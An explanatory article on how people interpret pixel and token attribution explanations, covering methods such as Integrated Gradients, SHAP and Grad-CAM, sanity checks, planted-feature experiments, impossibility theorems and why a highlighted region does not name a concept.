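# How people interpret pixel and token attribution explanations

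## What attribution highlights are and what makes an input raw

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for its contribution to that prediction. For images and text, software usually shows these numbers as colours laid over the pixels or words. The result is called a saliency map, or heatmap, and each coloured pixel or word in it is a highlight. Developers use attribution methods to debug models, and some deployed products show attributions to the people who act on the predictions. How these readers interpret a highlight is a separate question from how the method produced the numbers.

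*Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, applies three attribution methods to an image classifier's prediction for a photograph of a dog next to a copy of the book. The classifier, VGG-16, chooses among 1,000 classes and labels the photograph "Greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book.

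For text, *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) describes training DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify short English sentences as positive or negative. In one positive review, the words "wonderful" and "engaging" received the higher scores. Kancharla drew the scores as bars, but colour is just as common. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that colours the words themselves. In its example, an emotion classifier is given the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" and predicts joy, mainly because of "thrilled".

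In each case the reader receives a label and a marked-up input. The reader can be fairly sure what the colour on "thrilled" marks, because it is a word anyone can look up. In the dog image the colour marks a patch of pixels, and the reader has to decide whether the patch is a snout, brown fur or a sharp edge against the background.

### One score per entry

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Match*, write an attribution method as a function M(f, x, y) = e, where f is the model, x the input, y the output to explain, and e the explanation. The input is a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The explanation is a list of the same length, e = (e₁, …, eₙ), in which eᵢ is the attribution score of xᵢ. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 entries, so it gets 10,000 scores.

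Some methods also require a reference input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution relative to such an input, called a baseline, which represents the absence of whatever might have caused the prediction. For object recognition, they use a black image. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also uses a baseline, and defines an attribution method as a function that takes an input, a baseline and a model and returns one contribution for each entry of the input.

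Each set of attribution scores explains one output, the y in the definition, and a reader who doesn't know which output that is cannot interpret the colours. An emotion classifier with six classes has six outputs, and the same sentence has a different set of scores for each. A model that writes text makes a new prediction for every token (a word or piece of a word), so its scores form a table of inputs against outputs. The library of Poché and colleagues lets the user click on one output token at a time. In their example, a hand-written phrase about language models, "language" has the top score for the output token "models".

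The definition also doesn't specify what counts as an entry. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists several options for images: single pixels, square patches, superpixels (clusters of neighbouring pixels), or named attributes such as "furry" and "two ears". It warns that a value of 100% for "two ears" describes the picture, whereas an attribution score would describe how much the two ears influenced the prediction.

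In text, the unit may be a token, word, phrase or sentence, and the choice affects what a reader can learn. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a restaurant suited a customer. The restaurant served only steak tartare, and the customer did not eat raw meat. The model correctly advised against it. Scores for whole sentences highlighted the two relevant sentences but did not show whether the model had taken into account that tartare was the *only* dish. The user therefore split the sentences into phrases and ran the method again on the same model. The phrases about the single dish scored high, and a measure of how well the scores predict the effect of deleting or inserting text rose from 0.77 to 0.96. However, the user already had the right answer in mind when choosing the phrases.

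### A pixel and a blood pressure reading

Machine-learning researchers often call images "unstructured data". Cinà and colleagues use the term but consider it a misnomer, because pixels have a rich mathematical structure that comes from the distances between them. But images lack a list of named variables. "Raw input" is a plainer name for such data, whether pixels, sound or text.

A low-level feature is a single entry of the input, such as one pixel value. A high-level feature is a pattern across many entries, such as the pixels that together form the shape and colour of a dog's head. Cinà and colleagues argue that in an image only these patterns can carry meaning, not individual pixel values.

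Compare an electronic health record. A value of 180 in the field for systolic blood pressure, the pressure in the arteries when the heart contracts, tells a clinician something before she has looked at any other field. Now suppose that a model predicts a high risk for this patient and that an attribution method ranks systolic blood pressure as the largest factor. The clinician knows what the score belongs to, and she can argue with it. She may find the reading worrying too, or she may know that it is a by-product of medication she controls. Pacmed Critical, a device in use at the Amsterdam University Medical Center, presents attributions in this manner to support decisions about discharge from intensive care: it lists the top factors and colours them by whether they raise or lower the risk. (Pacmed is one of Cinà's own affiliations.)

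The claim implies only that the clinician can tell what the score is attached to, not that the score is sensible or that the method computed it well. Health records also have high-level features, and for these a table is no easier to interpret than a picture. One example is a phenotype that no field records but that depends on a combination of glucose, body mass index and other values.

Attributions to named entries also leave much of a prediction unexplained. In a small user study of *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool that shows attributions alongside rules extracted from the model, all participants agreed that the tool made clear which features were important. They found it harder to work out why the model made a particular prediction, because features interact.

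Text is an intermediate case between pixels and blood pressure readings. Cinà and colleagues observe that some tokens have a meaning of their own and others acquire one only in context. The word "thrilled" has meaning on its own, as a blood pressure reading does. The pieces into which language models split rare words are closer to pixels, and Poché and colleagues score whole words by default because such pieces are difficult to interpret. The ordinary words in "made it worth it", an example from Boyle and colleagues, together express a judgement that none of them expresses alone.

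Context can also span the whole input. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, discusses a fact-checking model that compares a claim with evidence. The highest token scores might go to "Rodney", "California" and "USA". But it is the match between "Rodney" in the claim and "Rodney" in the evidence that supports the claim, and a list with one score per token cannot represent a match between two tokens. Sun therefore also considers methods that score pairs of tokens or phrases, such as "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County".

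*Explaining Black-box Model Predictions via Two-level Nested Feature Attributions with Consistency Property* (2024) uses the same vocabulary differently. Its high-level features are sentences and its low-level features are the words in them, so the researcher marks out the units at both levels in advance. A dog's head in a photograph is not marked out in the data, and the reader has to find it by looking.

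### Concepts

A concept is a property that people can name and recognise across different inputs, not just a high-level feature of one picture. In *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that sorts road scenes into safe and dangerous. A zebra crossing corresponds to no single pixel and occupies different pixels in every photograph, but people easily recognise it in all of them.

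*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the gap between a model's representations and human concepts using two vector spaces. The model's state lies in Eₘ, whose directions correspond to input features and internal activations. People think in Eₕ, whose directions correspond to concepts they understand. Interpreting the model means providing a function g: Eₘ → Eₕ, which may be imperfect and will never cover every concept people have. The paper defines a concept by examples, such as a set of hairstyles and textures for "curly".

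A saliency map leaves the reader to translate pixel scores into concepts. Kim and colleagues describe maps of two cat photographs, with the ears brighter in one than in the other, and ask whether these show how important ears were to the prediction "cat". The maps only score pixels in those two pictures, and the reader supplies the concept "ears".

### Faithful, plausible, understood

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from its plausibility, or how convincing it is to people. Researchers often conflate the two, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation she believes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful,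 she may be worse off than if it were unfaithful and unconvincing.

Grad-CAM's map of the dog photograph is implausible, but it could still be faithful if the network relied on the book. Alternatively, the network may have relied on the dog and Grad-CAM failed to show it. Molnar's chapter gives no way to tell which, because there is no ground truth to compare the map with. Sundararajan and colleagues had the same problem. They couldn't think of an empirical test that distinguished a faulty model from a faulty attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

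Without a ground truth, researchers tend to use plausibility instead. Kancharla defines faithfulness as the extent to which highlighted tokens match features that "plausibly influence" the prediction, and prefers Integrated Gradients to a method based on attention weights, partly because the attention method favoured punctuation and a marker that the model places before every sentence. The comparison describes no test of whether DistilBERT depends on the marker, so it largely ranks the methods by plausibility, and most people would agree that "wonderful" is the better answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who could judge it would already understand the model and need no explanation.

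Plausibility and faithfulness can also diverge in measurements. Sun compared explanations built from tokens, token pairs and phrase pairs. Phrase pairs did best on most properties, but they showed a trade-off between agreement with the passages that human annotators had marked and one standard measure of faithfulness, the model's loss of confidence when the highlighted text is removed. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that plausibility is an incentive of the explainer, not a property of the explanation, since people explain things to teach, to assign blame and sometimes to persuade.

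A faithful and plausible highlight can still mislead a reader who misunderstands it. Suppose a score correctly means that brightening a certain pixel would raise the probability of "cat", but the reader takes it to mean that the model has found an ear. The score does not support that belief. How well readers understand an explanation depends partly on their background. In the *XALIGN* study, participants who knew explanation methods could relate the scores to the extracted rules fairly readily, while a meteorology data expert with less of this background found the link less intuitive. Good understanding does not make up for a lack of faithfulness. A clinician can know exactly what "systolic blood pressure" refers to, and the score next to it may still misrepresent the model.

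### From score to decision

*Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* describes every step from a number to its consequences, using the case of a clinician whose model diagnoses metabolic disorders from medical images.

1. *Score.* An attribution method computes a number for each pixel.
2. *Display.* Software converts the numbers into colours over the image, and the colour falls on the liver.
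3. *Interpretation.* The clinician sees a build-up of fat there. Fatty liver is a known metabolic condition, and she recognises it.
4. *Conclusion about the model.* She assumes that the model has learned to detect fatty liver.
5. *Decision.* She trusts the model more, and this affects the care her patients receive.

The attribution method supplies only the score. The clinician introduces the words "fatty liver" when she interprets it. The model may well have learned to detect the condition, or it may respond to some other property of the same pixels, and she cannot tell which from the colours.

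Good decisions by users don't show that the attribution scores were right. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system to demonstrate this. It highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they accept the correct outputs more often and do better at their task, even though the highlighted tokens have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

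## What the numbers behind a highlight measure

Attribution methods compute different quantities. For the same model and image, one method can give a pixel a high score and another can give it zero, even when both calculations are correct. Readers who see a bright patch on a saliency map usually conclude that the patch was important to the prediction, but "important" describes each of these quantities only loosely.

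### Six methods

In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's score for the class in question, xᵢ is one pixel, and b is the baseline.

The gradient is the slope of the score with respect to one pixel:

∂f/∂xᵢ

A positive gradient at a pixel means brightening that pixel slightly would raise the score, and a larger absolute value means a stronger effect. A neural network's gradient fluctuates a lot between nearly identical images, so SmoothGrad averages it over many noisy copies of the image.

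Occlusion replaces one part of the input and records how far the score falls:

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

Occlusion measures how much the model's output score drops when one part of the input is missing and everything else stays in place. In practice, people tend to cover a patch of the image rather than a single pixel.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up slopes along a path:

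(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

The method fades gradually from the baseline to the image. Each pixel's score is its average gradient over all stages of the fade, multiplied by the total change in its value. The scores of all pixels add up to f(x) − f(b), a property that researchers call completeness.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the pixels are the players:

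Σ over all sets S without pixel i of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

In this formula, n is the number of pixels and f(S) is the score when the pixels in S keep their values and the others take baseline values. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the score when its original value is restored, taken over every possible order of restoring the pixels one at a time from the baseline. Shapley values are also complete. An image has far too many sets of pixels for an exact calculation, so SHAP, the best-known version of the method, estimates the values.

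LIME makes random variants z of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results. It chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ over z of π(z) × [f(z) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ]²

usually with a penalty for complicated fits. The factor π(z) gives more weight to variants close to the original. The score of a part is its weight wᵢ. For images, the parts are usually segments that LIME switches on and off.

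Grad-CAM doesn't score the input pixels directly. It uses the feature maps A₁, A₂, … of a network's last convolutional layer, which are coarse grids that record where in the image each learned pattern occurs:

ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ), where αₖ is the average of ∂f/∂Aₖ over all positions in the grid

Grad-CAM adds up the network's feature maps, weighting each by how much it raises the class score. ReLU then sets negative values to zero, so regions that count against the class disappear. Software stretches the resulting small grid over the image, so the highlights are broad blobs.

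### A worked example with two pixels

Suppose a model takes two pixels as input and outputs f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂). The output rises with the total brightness until it reaches 1, then stays there. A single ReLU unit can compute this as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and *Saliency Maps* uses a unit of this kind to explain saturation. In this example, both pixels are fully lit, so the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1.

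The total brightness is 2, well beyond the kink at 1, so a small change to either pixel doesn't affect the output, and the gradient is 0 for both. Occlusion also gives 0 for both, because blackening the first pixel leaves f(0, 1) = 1 and blackening the second leaves f(1, 0) = 1.

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline fades the image in through the points (α, α). The output climbs with slope 1 in each pixel until α = 0.5 and is flat afterwards, so the average slope is 0.5. Each pixel has moved by 1, so each scores 0.5. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the pixels can be added. In either order, the first pixel raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each pixel again scores 0.5.

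Now let the baseline be (1, 0), an image in which the first pixel is already lit. The first pixel doesn't change, so Integrated Gradients gives it 0. The second changes from 0 to 1, but the output stays at 1 throughout, so the second pixel also gets 0. The scores still add up to the change in output, f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 0.

LIME's result depends on how it makes the variants. If it adds noise too small to bring the total below 1, both pixels get 0. If it switches each pixel on and off, weights the four combinations equally and uses no penalty, each pixel gets 0.5. Grad-CAM can't produce a value here because the function has no convolutional layer.

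| Method | Scores of x₁ and x₂ | Everyday question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | Would the output change if this pixel were slightly brighter or darker? |
| Occlusion of one pixel | 0 and 0 | Does the model need this pixel when it has all the others? |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | How do the pixels share the difference between this image and a black one? |
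| Integrated Gradients, baseline (1, 0) | 0 and 0 | How do the pixels share the difference between this image and one with the first pixel lit? |
| LIME with pixels on or off | 0.5 and 0.5 | Over many partly blanked images, how much does this pixel add on average? |

For Grad-CAM, the question would be where in the image the network found the patterns that raise this class score.

All the scores in the table are correct, but people can misread them. Two zeros from occlusion don't mean that the model ignores both pixels, because blackening both takes the output from 1 to 0. An X-ray with two identical hospital stamps, either of which is enough for the model, would produce the same misunderstanding. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, describe this problem in a common way of evaluating attributions, which removes the top features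 one after another. If either of two features is enough, removing the first doesn't change the output, so that feature looks useless.

The baseline also matters because Integrated Gradients multiplies by xᵢ − bᵢ. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores 0 even if the model recognises the object by its darkness. *Saliency Maps* also describes an experiment by Kindermans and colleagues, who added the same constant to every image and adjusted the network's first layer to compensate. The predictions did not change, but the explanations from Integrated Gradients did. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) compared two baselines and found that the choice affected performance. They add that without strong knowledge of the data and the model, nobody can tell in advance which baseline is right for a task.

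### Randomising the model

A saliency map that would look the same for any model can't answer questions about a particular one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random values in stages, from the output down to the input, and recomputing the map at each stage. A map that explains the trained model should change substantially as the learned weights are replaced. One of the networks they tested was Inception v3, an image classifier, which they randomised in 17 steps.

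The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU unit on the way back, produced nearly the same map throughout, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later reported that, among the methods it visualised, all those that leave the gradients unmodified on the way back were sensitive to randomisation.

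With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed maps fell to zero. The outline survives because the method multiplies the slopes by the input, and a photograph of a bird multiplied by random numbers still shows the bird. A display that shows only the size of each score therefore hides the change in signs.

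In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised the wrong labels, scoring over 95% on the training images but no better than chance on new ones. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. An analyst who saw only the highlighted image might well have accepted the explanation.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" found that some saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp transitions and uses no model or training data. A very small network shows a possible reason. With one layer of 3×3 filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there and changes only at edges, which makes an object's outline appear even when the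 filters are random.

These tests became a standard, but two replies weaken their conclusions about individual methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounded the results. A typical handwritten-digit image contains only the digit, so an untrained network may respond to it and a trained one should too. Similar maps are therefore not necessarily evidence against the method. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the trained network should respond to different parts of the image than the untrained one. In one, each image held two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks. In the espresso example, it highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

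In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to the test. The first is that it gives better scores to maps that change more, and pure noise changes every time. They prove that, under mild conditions, a map uncorrelated with the original minimises the expected value of a standard similarity measure. A noisy method can therefore score better than an informative one. The second objection is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the procedure. If those layers do not respond to part of an image, such as the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave that part dark before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, a network with connections that skip layers, randomising certain layers barely changed the output, so a faithful map should barely change either. Guided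 Backpropagation, which fails the sanity check, clearly outperformed the gradient and Integrated Gradients in their occlusion tests.

Both replies are consistent with the idea that a map should depend on the model, but they show that passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that a map is accurate. The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between a new architecture's maps before and after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Low similarity does make it unlikely that the maps are just tracing edges in the image, but random speckle would also have low similarity, so the result cannot show that the highlights are in the right place.

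### Planting the answer in the data

Checking the location of a highlight requires a model whose evidence is known. Zhou and colleagues created such models by altering the training data. They took photographs of easily confused bird species, assigned the labels at random, and then modified every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring it or shifting its hue. Since the labels are unrelated to the birds, a network that reaches high accuracy must be using the modification.

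They trained 100 networks, and 70% exceeded 95% accuracy on test images. For each of those networks, they calculated the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that fell inside the region where a modification could occur. That share should be close to 100%, but none of the five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69%. The regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have averaged 40%.

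The maps often marked a watermark better than they marked the empty spot where one was missing, even though its absence was the reason for a negative prediction. SHAP also marked large watermarks more reliably than small ones, but readers would want the map most for the small ones because they can spot large ones without help.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment on beer reviews. They again assigned the labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. The model exceeded 97% accuracy, which was possible only by using the articles. People often display a model's attention weights as highlights. These weights determine how much each word contributes to the model's summary of the text. In this model, the articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight and made up 7.9% of the words.

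Models that first select a few words and then classify from those words alone did much better, and most found the articles almost perfectly. But when only half of each review contained informative articles, the models also selected uninformative ones from the other half, and a reader would naturally have assumed that those mattered too.

Planting a feature does not guarantee that a model uses all of it. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network that reached 100% training accuracy on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge, but learned to use only those at the edge. A map that left the centre dark would have been correct, yet it would have scored lower in a simple comparison with the planted features. The bird experiment is less exposed to this problem because it checks only whether the attribution stays inside the region, not whether it fills it. It does assume that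 a score should show what the model relied on. The gradient in the two-pixel example would not meet that standard, even though it is correct as a slope.

### Highlights on whatever stands out

In a well-known success story for attribution methods, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a classifier trained to tell horses from cars. They applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs, and the resulting map highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark appeared mostly in one class, so the model seemed to have learned a shortcut and LRP seemed to have detected it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if the model had not learned that shortcut.

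They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the confounded condition, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark. In the balanced condition, half of the dogs and half of the cats did. In the third, no training image had one. The models trained in the confounded condition learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on confounded test images and 0.79 on balanced ones.

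Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, to the same test images with and without the watermark. They divided the average score in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and, under all three conditions, about 2 with it. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. In the comparison of confounded with balanced training, whether the model had been able to use the watermark as a shortcut explained at most 3%, so a reader who saw the watermark highlighted could not have told which model had the shortcut.

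Reversing the number code for colours, so that dark pixels have high values and bright pixels low ones, doesn't change the picture, and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before. But one version of LRP and a gradient-based version of SHAP now gave the bright watermark *less* attribution than the same area without it, as did Integrated Gradients in two of the three conditions. A likely reason is that the formula for Integrated Gradients includes the factor xᵢ − bᵢ. With a baseline of zero, this factor is large for pixels with high values, which are now the dark ones. Deconvolution, which is closely related to the gradient and lacks that factor, kept highlighting the watermark.

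The study judges a highlight by whether the highlighted feature is informative about the label, but a model can also respond to an uninformative feature. The networks trained without watermarks ranked animals worse when watermarks appeared in the test images (an AUROC of 0.85 on confounded images, down from 0.90), so the watermark did affect their output, and part of the highlight on it may have been faithful. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, which discards the signs that had changed in the randomisation tests. They used one type of convolutional network with default settings for every method, and did not control how much attribution the animals should have received. Their results still undermine the inference in the horse story that a highlighted watermark means the model learned a shortcut.

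### What the impossibility theorems prove

Readers often want to know what would happen if something changed, such as whether the output would rise, or change at all, if a pixel were brighter. Even a correctly computed score may be useless for this. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a large class of methods, readers cannot answer such questions from the scores.

If a model f has a single input x, completeness fixes that input's score at f(x) − f(b), where b is the baseline. Suppose b = 0, x = 1, f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. One such model might rise steadily from x = 0 through x = 1 and beyond. Another might rise to 2 at x = 0.5 and still be falling when it reaches 1 at x = 1. The input's score is 1 in both models, but increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

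The general theorem has three assumptions:

- The method is complete, and it is also linear: if the model is a plain sum of functions of single features, each feature's score is what its own function would receive alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.
- The feature can vary continuously over an interval around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. A black image normally does.
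- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are.

Under these assumptions, every combination of local behaviour and score occurs in some model, so a score doesn't narrow down the behaviour. Suppose a reader uses some rule to decide from the scores whether the output rises or falls with a feature. The rule's sensitivity is its worst-case chance of detecting a fall, and its specificity is its worst-case chance of not reporting a fall when the output rises. The theorem is that specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, so the rule is no better than tossing a coin.

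The theorem describes the worst case over all models in the class, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image experiments changed one pixel at a time, whereas people look at regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments do not show how well the methods do on a region the size of a watermark.

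The result has several limits. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour. The gradient, being a slope, is provably reliable for sufficiently small changes. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM and occlusion because they are not complete, but that isn't evidence in their favour. SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores are still a valid way to divide the difference from a baseline. The theorem is about using that division to predict what a change would do.

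A more direct way to answer the question is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for a watermark held in ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs. About 20,000 runs are enough to determine whether a 5% change in those pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. But someone has to suspect the watermark first, and Zhou and colleagues note that developers turn to attribution methods because they cannot anticipate every artefact in their data.

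## Why a highlighted region does not name a concept

Even if an attribution method had none of these faults, and its scores described exactly how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction, a highlighted region would not show which feature the model used. A radiologist who saw a kidney highlighted would know that those pixels mattered, but not whether the model responded to the kidney's outline, its texture, its brightness, or a pattern for which radiology has no name. The highlight would fall in the same place in each case because all of these occupy the same pixels.

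### Meaning and translation

In *Semantic Match*, Cinà and colleagues trace the problem to the form of the explanation. A neural network stores what it has learned as arrays of numbers, and nobody can tell what they mean by looking at them. An attribution method produces another array, which is useful only if it has a clearly defined meaning and an unambiguous translation into human terms. A red patch on a photograph lacks both, unlike the blood pressure field in a health record, since clinics measure blood pressure by a fixed protocol and clinicians know the term.

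It is easy to overlook that a highlighted region does not name a concept, because software lays the colours over the picture. The reader recognises a dog's head under the red patch and assumes the patch means "dog's head". Cinà and colleagues consider this step ill-advised because it gives the reader an illusion of understanding.

They use the term "semantic match" for a translation that holds up across inputs. Let e be the explanation of one prediction and θ the reader's translation of it, for example "the highlight marks the animal's tail". A match requires two things:

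- Whenever the model's explanation resembles e, θ is true.
- Whenever θ is true, the explanation resembles e.

A single heatmap can't establish either condition. Cinà and colleagues sketch a case where the first condition fails. A picture of a dog produces a heatmap that seems to mark the head, but a second, spurious picture produces the same heatmap. They later developed ways to measure both conditions, but these require many inputs, and most people reading a heatmap have only one.

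*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) requires that examples of a concept look alike and differ from examples of other concepts. One highlighted region is only one example, so it is not enough to identify a concept.

### A husky and a flute

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a Siberian husky, one giving the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. Anyone who saw only the first would probably conclude that the network recognises huskies by their faces, but the same reasoning applied to the second would imply that it recognises flutes by husky faces.

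Rudin concludes that a user who knows where a network looks still does not know what it does with that part of the image. She grants that saliency maps can help find parts of an image that a classifier leaves out. She also objects to the habit of publishing maps only for the correct label, because the maps for all labels could be identical even if the model were always wrong.

The similarity between the husky and flute maps has two possible explanations. Rudin attributes such similarities to saliency maps tending to highlight edges, which would be a fault of the method. But a faithful method could produce the same two maps. If the dog's face is the only part of the photograph that affects the network much, it may be the main influence on every label's score, including that for "flute". In either case, the husky map does not support the conclusion about faces.

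Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) made a related criticism of explanations in health care. As *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) reports it, explanations can help people examine a model in general but not judge an individual case, because users often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible and so rely on unfounded intuition. Cinà and colleagues agree about images but disagree about other kinds of data, such as health records. When a highlight on an image has the shape of a kidney, the user has no access to the model's own representation and can't check whether the model found a kidney there or something spurious.

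*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) describes attributions as marking the regions that especially influenced how a model represents its input. Attributions don't show the representation itself, which a reader of the husky map would need to know.

### Three models of one patch

The husky example can't separate a faulty map from an ambiguous one, but a small calculation can. Take a patch of four pixels with the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, which looks like narrow stripes. Three models each compute a score from it:

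A = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄

B = 1.25 × (|x₁ − x₂| + |x₃ − x₄|)

C = 1.25 × (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)

Model A measures brightness. Model B measures the contrast within each pair of pixels, regardless of which is brighter. Model C also measures this contrast, but counts it as positive only when the first pixel is brighter.

| Patch | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 (the one in the image) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
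| 0, 0, 0, 0 (blacked out) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (uniform grey) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 (stripes swapped) | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

Blacking out the patch lowers every model's output by 2.0, so a method that scores whole regions gives the patch the same score in all three. That score is correct for each model, but a reader who sees stripes under the highlight may well conclude that the model detects stripes, which is wrong for model A and only partly right for model C.

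Scoring single pixels helps a little. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives model A's pixels scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, and model B's pixels 1.125, −0.125, 1.125 and −0.125. The negative scores mean that in model B the dark pixels count against the bright ones. Without the signs, however, each of B's scores is exactly 1.25 times A's, so software that drops the signs and scales the colours to the highest score would draw identical maps for the two models. Models B and C have identical scores, including the signs, and identical gradients, because they differ only on patches that aren't in the picture.

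A reader who looks at a highlighted region and names a concept, such as stripes, is predicting how the model will respond to other inputs. A saliency map of one image can't confirm that prediction, but one could test it by covering the stripes with grey patches or swapping them for another pattern.

A trained network may use patterns that people would not recognise. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for small sets of pixels that were enough for a confident prediction. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, networks remained confident after the researchers had masked 95% of the image and people could no longer make out anything relevant in the rest. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, pixels at the border of the picture were enough to train and test a classifier. A network may use more than these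 pixels when it has the whole image, but the results show that a confident prediction need not rest on something a person could name.

### Tokens, negation and function words

Text only partly avoids this problem, and Cinà and colleagues advise caution with it. Suppose a model splits a drug's name into three tokens, and the middle one gets a high score. That token may also occur in the names of unrelated drugs, so the reader can't tell whether the model recognised this drug, a family of drugs or just a sequence of letters. Adding up the token scores gives a score for the whole word, but scores of 0.4 and −0.4 add up to zero, which makes the word look irrelevant even though its tokens affected the output in opposite directions.

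Negation is harder because it changes the effect of another word. For example, two models might score how negative a review is. In the first, "good" scores −1, "bad" scores 1, and "not" scores 0 on its own but reverses the sign of either word. The second gives 1 to any text that contains "not" and 0 to everything else. Both give "not good" a score of 1.

For the first model, Shapley values average over the two orders in which the words can be added. If "good" comes first, it changes the score from 0 to −1, and "not" then raises it by 2. If "not" comes first, it changes nothing, and "good" then raises the score by 1. The averages are 1 for "not" and 0 for "good". For the second model, "not" adds 1 in either order and "good" adds nothing, so the values are again 1 and 0. A reader who sees "not" highlighted might credit either model with understanding negation, but on "not bad" the first model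 gives −1 and the second still gives 1.

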